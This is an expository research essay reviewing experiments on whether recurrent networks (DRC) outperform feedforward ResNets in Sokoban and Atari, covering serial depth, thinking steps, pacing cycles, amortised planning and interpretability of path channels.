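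The ResNet has more layers per step than DRC(3,3) but plays worse. A ConvLSTM update is more elaborate than a convolution, since it includes gates and a summary of the whole board, but it's hard to see how that alone would make up for 16 fewer convolutions. The ResNet also has more than enough layers for information to cross the 10×10 board, because its 4×4 filters let each layer draw on squares up to two away. Depth per step alone therefore can't explain why DRC(3,3) does better, but depth accumulated over several steps still could, because DRC(3,3) can continue an earlier calculation while the ResNet has to start again at every move.

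One objection is that training may not make good use of extra layers. *Symbolic Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes a Sokoban agent that represents the board as a graph and passes messages along its connections before choosing a move. It solved 96% of test levels after a billion steps, the same as the original ResNet. More rounds of messages made it learn faster and play better up to a point, but with 15 or 20 rounds it learned nothing. The ResNet did learn, but perhaps it would have used its 27 layers better if they had been easier to train.

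Recurrent agents don't always outperform feedforward ones. In the replication, DRC(1,1) did worse than the ResNet on the medium levels, even though only DRC(1,1) carries state. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this to its having fewer weights, but it also does only about an eighth as much arithmetic per move. This result is less certain than the others because their training runs for DRC(1,1) were unstable and did not match the original learning curves. Still, it suggests that carrying state does not fully make up for doing very little computation at each step.

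### The same network with its state reset

The closest thing to a true measurement of the benefit of recurrence in Sokoban comes from the memoryless agent used to produce the medium levels, a DRC(1,1) whose state was reset at every step. It solved around 95% of the easy levels. An ordinary DRC(1,1) has the same weights and does the same computation per step, so the difference between their solve rates would show how much carrying state between steps helps.

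Guez and colleagues plot a learning curve for the ordinary DRC(1,1) but don't state its final success rate. Another of their experiments gives a rough upper limit. When they tested agents trained with four boxes on levels with seven, the success rate of DRC(1,1) fell by 18.5% to under 80%, so it must have solved fewer than about 98.5% of the levels with four boxes. On that estimate, carry-over improved this small network's success rate on ordinary levels by at most three or four percentage points.

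Even that estimate is uncertain, because Guez and colleagues mention the reset agent only as a tool for making levels and don't report its learning curve, number of runs or training time. The two agents may have trained for different lengths of time, in which case carry-over alone would not explain the difference between them.

The 95% is also surprisingly high for such a simple network. With a blank state and a single tick, the ConvLSTM's forget gate has no effect and its summary of the previous output is empty, so it acts as one gated convolution after the encoder's two. This three-layer memoryless network still did better than the nine-layer CNN, which solved 92% after a billion steps. Either the reset agent trained for longer, or the CNN was a weak baseline. If the CNN was weak, some of the seven-point gap between it and DRC(3,3) is not due to memory.

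A version of DRC(3,3) that resets its recurrent state at every time step would be a better test, because it would differ from the most successful agent only in not carrying that state over. Neither Guez and colleagues nor Taufeeque and colleagues report one.

### How the choice of levels affects the comparison

The medium set contains only levels that the reset DRC(1,1) failed, so it favours any agent that fails on different levels. Suppose two agents each fail 5% of ordinary levels, independently of each other. On the levels that the first agent always fails, it scores zero and the second solves 95%, so the second looks far better even though the two are equally good overall.

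The effect should be much weaker for the ResNet because it is a different network from the filter. But both are memoryless, and if memoryless agents tend to fail on the same levels, the medium set will be disproportionately hard for the ResNet. The 17-point gap on that set may therefore overstate how much better DRC(3,3) is.

The failure rates suggest that this bias is not the main reason for the gap. The ResNet fails three times as often as DRC(3,3) on unfiltered levels (2.1% against 0.7%), but only 1.7 times as often on medium levels (40.6% against 23.4%). If the filter had mostly picked out levels that are especially hard for memoryless agents, the ratio would probably have risen. The comparison is imperfect, because the ratio has to shrink as levels become so hard that both agents fail most of them. The gap in percentage points does widen, but that could be simply because the medium levels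 are harder for both agents.

The hard levels provide a useful check because they are medium levels that a recurrent agent failed. Guez and colleagues had trained that agent, a DRC(3,3), on easy and medium levels until it solved around 85%. This selection works against DRC(3,3) agents, but Taufeeque and colleagues still found that the ResNet did worse than DRC(3,3) on the hard levels. The hard set doesn't remove the earlier bias entirely, because its levels had already passed through the memoryless filter.

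Performance on medium levels also depends on which levels an agent trained on. After a billion steps, a DRC(3,3) that Guez and colleagues trained directly on medium levels solved 91.5% of them, whereas the replication's agent, trained on unfiltered levels, solved 70.4%. The replication's medium-level results therefore reflect both how well each network can play these levels and how well it generalizes to levels harder than those it trained on. Guez and colleagues give no result for a feedforward network trained on medium levels, and a ResNet might catch up if it were trained on them too.

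### Atari games

The results are more mixed in Atari games, where it is less clear that the agent sees everything relevant. In *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers*, Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021) trained agents separately on 20 games. The recurrent agent had a 15-layer convolutional network followed by a 256-unit LSTM, with 1.6 million weights in total. The feedforward agent was the same network without the LSTM and had 1.1 million weights.

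After 50 million steps, the LSTM and feedforward agents were each clearly better in eight Atari games. After 200 million, the LSTM was clearly better in ten and the feedforward agent in four. In Space Invaders, the feedforward agent scored 48,150 points to the LSTM's 12,461 after 50 million steps, but 53,455 to the LSTM's 137,657 after 200 million. In Sokoban, the recurrent agent leads early and the feedforward agent gradually closes the gap. In Atari, the LSTM gained on the feedforward agent with more training, so faster learning can't be the whole benefit of recurrence there.

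The LSTM agent was about 45% larger than the original feedforward agent, so Irie and colleagues also trained a feedforward agent with 1.7 million weights. They replaced the LSTM with a gated layer that has no memory, which controls for both the extra layer and the extra weights. The scores below are for 200 million steps.

| Game | LSTM | Feedforward, 1.1 million weights | Feedforward, 1.7 million weights |
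| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Berzerk | 1,150 | 343 | 320 |
| Gopher | 124,914 | 61,350 | 42,851 |
| Seaquest | 12,643 | 667 | 660 |
| Space Invaders | 137,657 | 53,455 | 95,629 |

The extra weights helped only in Space Invaders, where they closed about half the gap, so size alone doesn't explain the LSTM's lead in these games. But Irie and colleagues tested the larger feedforward agent only on games where the LSTM was already ahead. They don't show whether the larger agent would have won more of the other 16, or whether the overall count of ten to four would change if the agents were the same size.

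The feedforward agent's wins can be just as large. It scored 60,527 to the LSTM's 24,873 in Battlezone, and 56,459 to 25,106 in James Bond. Irie and colleagues measured the spread of scores by testing the same trained agents repeatedly, so it doesn't show how much a second training run would differ. Some of the LSTM's wins may come from remembering things that the current picture leaves out, such as which way an object is moving.

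*Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski et al., 2019) introduced R2D2, a recurrent agent, and compared it with a feedforward version of the same agent. Recurrence improved performance even in games that do not obviously require memory, such as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. R2D2 also exceeded human-level performance in 52 of 57 Atari games, but that result alone is weak evidence about the effect of recurrence, because R2D2 also had a new training method and learned from a very large amount of play.

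Such agents are also hard to train on equal terms. R2D2 stores its experience and learns from it later, after the weights have changed. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) describes two ways of supplying the recurrent state when the network returns to an old episode. Storing the state along with the observations takes little computation, but the stored state becomes less accurate as the weights change. Running the network over some earlier observations first, known as burn-in, gives a fresher state but uses computation on steps from which the agent doesn't learn. A feedforward agent needs no recurrent state, so if both agents train on the same number of environment steps, the recurrent one may need more computation or have to learn from outdated states.

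The simplest way to train a recurrent network on replayed sequences is to start each one from a blank state. *Reinforcement learning with world model* (2019), discussing the R2D2 experiments, suggests that this may be good enough for the Atari games that are mostly fully observable, though it keeps the network from learning to use long-term memory. If that is right, recurrence can help in those games without carrying information for longer than one training sequence.

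Kapturowski et al. suggest that recurrent training may also help the network learn better representations of its observations. Recurrence would then help by improving training, even if the finished agent made little use of its carried state.

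## Does recurrent state supply serial computation that one step cannot hold?

Recurrence could also help the finished agent directly, by letting it continue a calculation that is too long for one step. The argument has four parts:

1. In a fully observed task, the best action is a function of the current observation.
2. For some observations, computing that function takes more layers in sequence than the network has in one step.
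3. Carry-over lets the network continue at the next step from where it stopped. If the observation changes little in the meantime, $k$ steps provide up to $k$ times the serial depth.
4. A network that is short of depth can therefore choose better actions with carry-over than without it.

The theorem on memoryless policies guarantees that the best action depends only on the observation. Whether a network can compute that action in one step depends on the network and the levels, so only experiments can settle it.

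The claim about $k$ times the depth needs qualifying because the board changes between moves. Of the 90 layer updates behind DRC(3,3)'s tenth move, only the last nine use the latest picture. The older results are still useful if they concern things that have stayed the same, as most things in Sokoban do. A move changes at most three squares (the one the player leaves, the one it enters and the one a pushed box enters), and walls and targets never change. A route that the network worked out three steps ago for a box on the far side of the board is therefore usually still good. In a game where everything moves at every step, old results would go out of date quickly, and carrying them over would add less usable depth.

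The conclusion is also only that such a network can do better. Training still has to find weights that continue a calculation across steps. The agent has to act at every step, even before the calculation is finished, so its early moves must not ruin the level.

### How hard is Sokoban for a network of fixed depth?

*Sokoban is PSPACE-complete* (Culberson, 1997) shows how to build a Sokoban level that simulates a computer with limited memory. The level has a solution exactly when the computer halts and accepts its input, and the number of moves in the solution grows in proportion to the length of the input plus the computer's running time. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes, and "complete" means that every problem in the class can be translated into Sokoban. Because a computer with little memory can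 run for a very long time before it repeats a state, some levels have solutions with far more moves than the board has squares. *PSPACE-Completeness of Sliding-Block Puzzles and Other Problems* extends the result to levels without walls.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) defines a problem as parallel if a network of polynomial width can solve it with a number of layers that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size, and as inherently serial otherwise. Feedforward networks with a fixed number of layers, polynomial width and fixed numerical precision can solve only a small subset of the parallel problems, known as TC⁰. A recurrent network avoids this limit because it can run for more steps on larger inputs. Most theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems with polynomial-time solutions are inherently serial.

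Liu and colleagues also construct Markov decision processes (MDPs) in which even an approximately optimal policy is inherently serial. Like all finite MDPs, these have memoryless optimal policies, so the current observation is enough to determine an optimal action. But if the common belief is right, no feedforward network of fixed depth and polynomial width can compute an optimal or approximately optimal policy for every size of the task.

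It's less clear that Sokoban is such a case. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which probably means that no polynomial-time method solves every level. For problems that hard, as Liu and colleagues point out, the amount of computation matters more than whether it is serial. Carrying state through all 120 steps of an episode multiplies the depth of DRC(3,3) by 120, which makes little difference to a problem that needs exponential time. Sokoban's complexity is therefore a reason to expect every small network to fail on some levels, with or without memory.

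The theory also describes how difficulty grows with the size of the board, whereas the training boards are all the same size. Each of the 64 playable squares can hold one of seven things (wall, floor, target, box, player, box on target or player on target), so there are at most $7^{64}$ boards, or about $10^{54}$. A wide enough network could in principle store the best action for each of them in a couple of layers. The theoretical results are also for the worst case, and randomly generated levels may be much easier. Guez and colleagues' reset DRC(1,1) solved around 95% of ordinary levels with only three convolutions before each move, so if one step is too short, it is too short for only a minority of levels.

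The remaining claim is practical, that a network with about a million weights is too small to have the width it would need to replace depth. Robot-control results that Liu and colleagues reproduce give an idea of how much width that takes. On a simulated humanoid, networks with eight layers of 256 units outperformed networks with four layers of 4,096 units, even though the wider networks had roughly a hundred times as many weights.

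### How far can one step reach?

In a network made only of 3×3 filters, information moves at most one square per layer.

Suppose the player stands at a fork between two winding corridors, and only one leads to the last box, 36 squares away. The network can find the right corridor by marking squares outwards from the box. The first layer marks the free squares next to the box, the second marks the free ones next to those, and so on, until the marks reach the player after 36 layers. A network with nine layers per step has marked only nine squares of the route when the agent makes its first move, so the marks don't yet distinguish the two corridors at the fork.

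If the network carries the marks over, they cover 18 squares by the second move, 27 by the third and 36 by the fourth. The agent can step back and forth near the fork until the marks arrive, then choose correctly. If the network doesn't carry them over, it starts marking again at every step and never gets beyond nine squares, so waiting doesn't help and the agent has to guess. Once the agent is within nine squares of the box, it no longer needs memory. The shortage of depth is therefore worst at the start of a level, when the remaining routes are longest.

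How much the corridor winds matters more than the size of the board. The playing area is eight squares across, so information about any square can reach any other within seven layers. The marks take longer because they have to go around the walls.

This method needs 36 layers, but others could need fewer. Marking from both ends at once would halve the number. If every square kept a list of the squares it can reach, the network could combine lists to double the length of the known routes each round, covering routes of 64 squares in six rounds. But each square would have to store 64 numbers just for this, and the network would need connections between distant squares, which 3×3 filters don't provide.

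Pooling is the DRC's one kind of long-distance connection, and it gives each layer averages and maximums over the whole board. A fact such as "some box is not yet on a target" can therefore reach every square in a single tick, so information is not strictly limited to moving one square per layer. But an average or a maximum doesn't record which squares the values came from, so pooling is poorly suited to tracing a corridor. When Guez and colleagues tested the agent without pooling, it ended with the same performance, so the local filters can evidently do most of the planning.

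Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found something close to the marking procedure in the weights of a trained DRC(3,3). Some channels, which they call path channels, hold future moves. For example, a high value at one square of a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Some of the filters extend a chain of these values one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a chain and erase it, so another route can replace it. Where two routes compete, other filters let the stronger suppress the weaker. The clearest use they describe for pooling comes after these steps, when four channels spread the agent's next move to every square for the output layers to read.

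In one of their levels, a box had two equally good routes to its target. Both appeared in the path channels during the first environment step, but the network chose between them only during the second, after at least 15 layer updates, and was still extending them in the third. The calculation therefore ran past the end of a step, but the extra time only decided between two routes that would each have solved the level.

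Taufeeque and colleagues also tested how much the agent relies on what these channels preserve. They erased the old contents of chosen channels and let the network recompute them from the previous observation, so the channels kept recent results but lost older ones. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels does not fully explain this difference, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%. So the agent relies heavily on older results. But the erasure removes finished plans as well as unfinished ones, and an agent may keep a finished plan only to avoid working it out again.

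### Giving a trained agent time to think

If one step gives the agent too little serial computation at the start of a level, extra steps before its first move should help. Each of these thinking steps repeats the same picture without carrying out the agent's action, so DRC(3,3) gets nine more layer updates on an unchanged board.

Guez and colleagues tested five trained copies of each network on the same 5,000 medium levels, with up to ten thinking steps at the start. The DRC agents solved about 5% more levels. A flat LSTM, whose state has no grid of squares, did not improve. Time and a recurrent state are evidently not enough by themselves, and the network also needs an operation that makes further progress when repeated. (The flat LSTM may also have been too weak a player to have a half-finished plan worth completing.)

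In the replication, Taufeeque and colleagues found a gain of 4.7% with six thinking steps. They also compared the outcome of each medium level with and without those steps.

| Outcome with six thinking steps | Share of levels |
| --- | --- |
| Solved, but not solved without them | 6.87% |
| Not solved, but solved without them | 2.23% |
| Solved either way, higher return | 18.98% |
| Solved either way, same return | 50.16% |
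| Solved either way, lower return | 5.26% |
| Not solved either way | 16.50% |

With the thinking steps, the agent solved about three in ten of the levels it would otherwise have failed. It also failed some levels it would otherwise have solved, which extra depth alone should not cause. In normal play the picture nearly always changes from one step to the next, so a long run of identical pictures may push the state towards values that the network never learned to handle. This could also explain why the solve rate fell slightly beyond 16 thinking steps.

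On the levels it solved only when given thinking steps, the agent seems to have failed at first because it acted before its computation had finished. Levels that needed more thinking steps had longer optimal solutions on average. On the levels that the agent solved only with six thinking steps, it had otherwise placed its first box on a target about four steps too early. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that with thinking time the agent placed the first three boxes later but the fourth sooner. In one published example, the agent first pushed a box one square to the right and then, while moving a second box, blocked the way for a third. After six thinking steps, it moved the second box first and solved the level.

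The depth account explains DRC(1,1) less well. Nine steps of DRC(1,1) contain as many layer updates as one step of DRC(3,3), so thinking steps should let the small network handle longer solutions. They helped it solve more levels, but the levels that needed more thinking steps did not have longer solutions. Perhaps its single layer has too few filters to build a long plan, no matter how many times it runs.

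Thinking steps add computation as well as depth, so the gain does not show that the network specifically lacked depth. A wider network might have done the same extra computation in a single step. However, the DRC does perform it in sequence, because each step starts from the results of the previous one.

The ResNet has no state, so Taufeeque and colleagues expected its plan not to improve from one environment step to the next, and their probes confirmed this. In DRC(3,3), by contrast, the decoded plan became longer and more accurate over the thinking steps and even between ticks of the same step. The ResNet's plan did improve from layer to layer within a step, but mainly in the early and middle layers, where a probe on a single layer reached an F1 score of 63.9%. The ResNet may not use its later layers to extend its plan, which may be part of the reason that its greater depth per step doesn't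 make it the better player.

Taufeeque and colleagues measured the effect of thinking steps as the solve rate with eight thinking steps minus the rate with none. Most of this effect appeared within the first 70 million of 2 billion training steps, and it grew slightly until about 200 million. After that it held steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones, perhaps, they suggest, because the agent became better at taking extra time on its own when needed. The agent therefore learns early to continue calculations across steps, and it was already doing so at 100 million training steps, when DRC(3,3) had its largest measured lead over the ResNet.

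### Does training reward extra computation?

In normal play the agent gets no penalty-free thinking steps, but it can gain time by pacing. Each step of pacing subtracts 0.1 points in the replication. It also delays every later reward, which reduces the reward's value because the discount factor is 0.97.

A rough calculation shows how much pacing must raise an agent's chance of solving a level to improve its expected return. Suppose a 30-step solution puts the boxes on their targets at steps 8, 15, 22 and 30, while a failed attempt places the first three at the same times and then runs to the 120-step limit. After discounting, the return is 4.5 points for solving the level and −1.3 for failing. Six steps of pacing at the start reduce these values to 3.2 and −1.6. To break even, an agent with a 50% chance of solving the level would have to raise it to about 67%, and one with a 77% chance would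 have to reach 99%.

Pacing on every level would therefore lower the agent's return, since six thinking steps raise the solve rate by less than five percentage points on average. Training should favour pacing only where the agent has a poor plan and can improve it quickly. This may also explain why thinking steps still help after 2 billion steps of training. The agent could solve more levels by taking more time, but under these rewards the extra time usually loses more reward than it gains.

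Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 cycles in the agent's play on medium levels, after merging those that overlapped. Most began within the first five steps. On hard levels, they used the probe for box directions to measure the agent's plan during cycles. They compared each step in a cycle with a step outside one, taken from a random episode at the same timestep.

| Measurement on hard levels | In cycles | Matched steps |
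| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe F1 at the start of the cycle | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Gain in F1 per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth of the plan per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

On medium levels, the gains in F1 were 1.40 points per step in cycles and 0.84 outside them.

The agent seems to pace when its plan is poor, although the probe's score measures agreement with the agent's later moves, so a low score could also mean that the agent has not yet decided what to do. The faster improvement is weaker evidence about pacing, because a plan that starts at 51% has more room to improve than one that starts at 68%. Both gains on hard levels are about 2% of the remaining gap to 100% per step. The network may be refining its plan at its usual rate while the cycle only delays the first push.

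If cycles only provide time, thinking steps should be able to replace them. Six thinking steps at the start of the level removed about 75% of the cycles that began in the first five steps, and more than 60% for DRC(1,1). Taufeeque and colleagues also interrupted the agent just before a cycle and gave it the same number of thinking steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps. *Pacing Outside the Box* reports another measure of this substitution, in which 82% of the cycles disappeared. So for most cycles, it makes little difference whether the agent walks in a circle or stands still.

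### Retraining with a cheaper way to wait

Taufeeque and colleagues next trained new DRC(3,3) agents that could choose to do nothing (a no-op). The penalty for a move was still 0.1 points, and the penalty for a no-op was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1, depending on the agent. They trained three agents at each no-op penalty for 800 million steps. The smaller the penalty, the more often the agents chose no-ops. The total number of steps spent in cycles, counting no-ops, stayed about the same or fell slightly. The agents solved between 60% and 70% of the medium levels.

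This is good evidence that training shapes the delay, because a less penalized way to stand still would not have replaced the cycles if they were only mistakes in finding a route.

The agents did not take more time when the step penalty was reduced, but the penalty accounts for the smaller part of the loss from a delay. In the 30-step example, six steps of pacing reduce the value of a solved level by 1.3 points, and more than half of that loss comes from discounting. Halving the penalty reduces the loss by only about a fifth, so any increase in waiting could easily be too small to see with three agents at each penalty setting.

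Some cycles are probably still accidental. A quarter of the early ones remained after six thinking steps, and in some cycles the plan improved no faster than it did elsewhere. Others have known causes unrelated to gaining time. After making a level unsolvable, the agent often walks in circles until the episode ends. In the level with two equally good paths, the agent turned back because it switched to the other path. Counting cycles doesn't distinguish this kind of switch from a pause.

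There is also little evidence that the network represents its own pacing. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle reached an F1 score of 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering "yes". Perhaps an agent without a settled plan steps back and forth simply because its preferred move keeps changing.

The depth argument doesn't depend much on which of these is right. Training will strengthen any harmless delay that leads to better results, whether or not the network represents it as a delay. Returning to an earlier board can improve the agent's next move only if its recurrent state has changed in the meantime. A memoryless agent that returns to the same board has the same chance of choosing a good move as before, and it has used extra steps.

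### Where more time doesn't help

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether more thinking steps would let the network solve much larger levels, as they would if it could continue its calculation indefinitely. They replaced the output layers, which accept only a 10×10 board, with a simple rule that combines the next-move probes from all squares. On medium levels, the rule chose the same move as the original layers 77.9% of the time. The modified agent solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10×10 in both dimensions. On most collections of levels, it benefited from two to four thinking steps but gained nothing further from more. However, one level needed 128 steps, and the agent solved another with up to 16 but failed it with 32 or more.

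They also built a series of simple but long levels in which the agent must move boxes from the left side to targets on the right through vertical lanes that zigzag across the board. The agent solved every size up to 15×15, which has five lanes. It failed at 16×16 and above, however many thinking steps it had. It took the boxes through some of the lanes but did not find the rest of the route.

A shortage of depth does not easily explain this. A slightly larger board makes the route only slightly longer, so a few more steps of nine layers should have been enough. The substitute output rule might be the cause, but the same rule worked at 15×15.

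A later experiment suggests a different cause. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights of the filters that extend plans by 1.4, and the agent then solved a 40×40 level. They explain that stronger filters let the network stabilise longer paths. A simple model shows why more thinking steps would not have the same effect. If each square passes on 95% of the activation it receives, less than 5% is left after 60 squares, however long the network runs. Multiplying by 1.4 raises 95% to 133%, so the signal no longer fades, and the gates keep it from growing without limit. A long route needs enough layers for the signal to reach the end and filters strong enough to keep it from fading, and thinking steps add only layers. Training on 10×10 boards may never have required filters strong enough for longer routes.

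Taufeeque and colleagues also found that thinking time is at most weakly related to the amount of search a level requires. They measured that search by counting the positions A* examined to find the level's shortest solution. A* is a standard search algorithm that examines positions in order of the moves made so far plus an estimate of the moves still needed, which they based on each box's distance to its nearest target. If the DRC worked through positions one at a time as A* does, it would need more thinking steps on levels where A* examines more positions.

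That result counts against one account of how the network uses its thinking steps, but not against the serial-depth argument. The number of positions A* examines measures total work, and the DRC can do much of that work in parallel because it updates every square at once and can extend several routes at the same time. In a level with thousands of short dead ends, A* would examine many positions, but a network that follows all the dead ends at once might need only a few layers to rule them out. The depth the network needs depends on the longest chain of computations in which each needs the result of the one before. Solution length is a better guide to that depth, and the levels that took DRC(3,3) more thinking steps did have longer solutions.

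## Does carrying results from step to step save work?

An agent that made the same plan again before every move would repeat a lot of work, even if one step had enough layers for the whole plan. Amortisation reduces this repetition by doing part of a computation at one step and reusing the result at later steps.

Suppose a level takes 30 moves and its plan takes 36 layer applications to work out. An agent that plans from scratch before every move needs 30 × 36 = 1,080 layer applications. An agent that does nine per step and keeps the results needs 30 × 9 = 270, a quarter as many. The first 36 build the plan, and the other 234 can maintain or improve it. However, the agent makes its first three moves before the plan is finished, and in Sokoban one bad push can make the level unsolvable.

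The fourfold saving is probably an overestimate. Fewer moves remain as the agent advances, so planning from scratch takes less work at later steps. If the work falls in proportion to the remaining moves, planning from scratch takes 558 layer applications in total, about twice the 270 needed when results are carried forward.

### Training does not reward saved computation

DRC(3,3) runs nine layer updates at every step, whether or not any useful computation remains. Over 30 moves, that makes 270 updates, even if an experimenter resets the network's state at every step. A different network with 36 layers per step would perform 1,080. A designer can save computation by choosing the smaller network, but training can't, because it only adjusts the weights, and the weights don't affect how many layers run.

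The reward doesn't depend on the amount of computation either, only on the boxes, the completion of the level and the number of moves. If two sets of weights give the same action probabilities in every situation, they have the same expected return, even if one repeats all its work at each step and the other repeats none. Taufeeque and colleagues' loss also has small penalties on the policy's outputs and on the weights of the policy and value heads. These penalties don't apply directly to the recurrent weights, and the researchers believe the penalties had essentially no effect.

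Gradient descent can therefore reinforce amortisation only if the network uses the freed capacity to choose better actions. If the plan is a chain of 36 calculations, each needing the previous result, the amortisation explanation is the same as the depth explanation.

Amortisation covers a case that the depth explanation does not, in which there is too much work for one step but no single part of it is long. Suppose that finding a route for one box takes nine layers and all of a network's channels, and that a second box needs the same. A memoryless network can work out only one route before each move. A recurrent network can find the first route at one step, keep it, and find the second at the next, so from its second move onwards it can take both into account. A memoryless network of the same depth could match it with twice as many channels. Memory therefore substitutes for extra width here,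 rather than for extra layers as in the case of the long chain.

The recurrent agent's lead could come from more total computation or from a longer sequence of layers. DRC(3,3) and the ResNet use roughly the same arithmetic per move, but by the tenth move DRC(3,3) can draw on 1.36 billion multiplications and the ResNet on only 144 million. In principle, researchers could separate the two explanations by widening one memoryless network, deepening another and checking which catches up with the recurrent agent. The existing feedforward baselines don't provide this test, because the ResNet is deeper than the CNN and also uses more arithmetic.

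DRC(1,1) fits the case of many short calculations better, since the levels where it needed more thinking steps did not have longer solutions. The extra steps may have let this small network finish several short calculations that did not all fit into one step.

### The plan grows in the DRC but not in the ResNet

If an agent reuses earlier results, its plan should improve during ordinary play as well as when an experimenter gives it time to think. Taufeeque and colleagues decoded the plan from DRC(3,3) and found that it grew longer and more accurate both during cycles and during the steps outside cycles that they used for comparison. Most of these comparison steps come from early in the episodes, when cycles are most common.

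The score could rise during an episode even if the network isn't planning further, because fewer moves remain to be predicted and moves in the near future are usually easier to predict than distant ones. The ResNet also has fewer moves left to predict as an episode goes on, but it carries nothing over between steps, and its decoded plan did not improve from step to step. The shorter horizon alone therefore probably doesn't explain the improvement in the DRC.

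The plan that the ResNet makes in one step still reaches far ahead. The probe with the F1 score of 84.5% predicted about 80% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, compared with at least 90% for DRC(3,3). These figures are not strictly comparable, because the ResNet probe used 1,024 activations per square on medium levels, while the DRC probe used 192 on hard levels. Both figures also measure agreement with the agent's own later moves, so an agent that makes the same bad plan at every step can score well.

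Carrying state does not guarantee a good long-range plan. The probe on DRC(1,1) reached an F1 score of only 72.3% and was worse at predicting distant box moves than near ones. The network's plan improved with thinking steps, but reached a lower level than DRC(3,3)'s.

### How the Sokoban network stores and extends a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, by Taufeeque and colleagues, describes how the network preserves its earlier work, which the decoded plans don't show. The network keeps this work in path channels, which make up 59 of the 96 channels in DRC(3,3). Of these, 20 hold future box movements, 10 hold future agent movements and 29 combine several directions. Of the remaining channels, eight mainly mark targets, boxes or the agent, eight hold the next move, and 21 have no clear interpretation.

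A plan begins as short segments at its two ends, the box and the target. The encoder's two convolutions have no nonlinear step between them, so Taufeeque and colleagues could merge them with the filters of a ConvLSTM gate into a single 9×9 filter that acts directly on the picture. The merged filters activate a few squares ahead of a box and a few squares leading up to a target. In the "box right" channel, for example, a target activates squares to its left, from which a box could be pushed onto it.

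The recurrent filters extend these segments, and a route turns when a filter copies a value into the channel for a different direction. The filters for going straight have larger weights, so a route tends to turn only when something blocks it. Walls, targets and neighbouring boxes add negative values that stop a segment from extending past them.

On a 20×20 board, the segments extended seven to ten squares from the box and from the target in the first four steps, about two squares per step from each end. At that speed, segments starting from the two ends of a 36-square route would meet after roughly seven to ten steps. The calculation with 36 layer applications was based on four steps, so the real network may act on an unfinished plan for longer than that.

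When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the values in the LSTM's memory cells with their averages at the first tick of every step, performance fell by 21%. Doing the same to the forget gate reduced performance by less than 3%. Replacing the layers' outputs, which also pass from step to step, left the agent unable to solve any level. The artificial averages probably caused some of that total failure, but the difference still suggests that the outputs, rather than the memory cells, carry most of the plan.

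The network has to rewrite its plan at every tick because its outputs reach the next tick only through the recurrent filters. The computation this takes doesn't grow with the length of the route, since one layer update refreshes every square at once. Building a route takes a series of updates because the segments grow outwards a little at a time, so carrying a plan to the next tick takes fewer updates than building it again.

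The weights that preserve a plan appear early in training. Taufeeque and colleagues measured the average weight from each short-term box channel to itself, which is positive if the channel reinforces its own contents. This average stayed near zero for the first 10 million steps. By 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training, the channels reinforced themselves and inhibited channels for other directions. Four other DRC(3,3) networks, trained from different random starting weights, also developed path channels and filters that extend plans.

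### Repairing and clearing the plan

Carrying a plan from step to step saves much more work because the agent can replace a part that fails and keep the rest. In one 20×20 level, the segment growing back from the target reached a junction and continued straight, because the filters for going straight are stronger. It later turned and ran into a wall. Negative values from the wall spread back along the failed branch and weakened it at the junction. The other branch then took over and joined the segment coming from the box, so the network kept the part of the route between the junction and the target.

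When Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values at the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated the test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where a plan had suddenly weakened beside a square with a negative value. Making that value positive stopped the weakening in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold distant moves and in 48.9% for channels that hold imminent ones. They suggest the rate is lower for imminent moves because negative values in those channels also help to choose between routes and avoid deadlocks.

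The network stores near and distant moves in separate channels because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. Short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels cover moves about 10 to 50 steps away. If one box must go right from a square and another must later go down from it, the short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel at that square, while a long-term "down" channel stores the later move. Once the first box has moved, the suppression ends and the later move passes into the short-term "down" channel. The network can therefore use a move it planned much earlier without computing it again.

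Part of the agent's plan comes from the plan for the boxes. To push a box down, the agent must stand one square above it, so the agent channels copy the box's route, shifted up by one square. The agent channels' own extension filters add the walking routes between pushes.

Each new observation removes completed moves from the plan, so the network doesn't need to count how many it has made. After a push, the observation shows the agent and the box on different squares. Filters that detect the agent and the box add values of the opposite sign to the plan, which cancels the move just made.

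Taufeeque and colleagues could not fully explain how the network uses its plan. The agent sometimes shortens its walk by pushing one box part of the way, moving another and then returning to the first, but their account does not cover how or when the network makes these switches.

### When carried results go out of date

Nothing in Sokoban happens by chance, so a correct plan stays correct if the agent follows it. In a task with random transitions, an unexpected event can ruin a plan before the agent finishes making it.

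Suppose the agent needs $m$ steps in a row without a surprise to complete a plan, and each step has probability $q$ of a surprise that destroys all its progress. The average number of steps it needs is

$$\frac{(1-q)^{-m}-1}{q}.$$

With $m=4$, this is about 4.6 steps when $q$ is 5% and 8.6 when $q$ is 25%. When $q$ is 50%, it is 30 steps, the length of the whole level in the earlier example. Carried results would then be worth little, and an agent might do better with a rough plan it can make in one step.

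Most surprises would destroy much less than this. If a Sokoban move occasionally failed, the walls and targets would not change and most box routes would still work. The form of the DRC's plan should also help, because its path channels attach each direction to a square. If a box fails to move, its square's channel still gives the direction for the next push. In an ordered list of moves, one failure would make every later move come a step too early. The Sokoban experiments don't test this, since every legal move in them succeeds.

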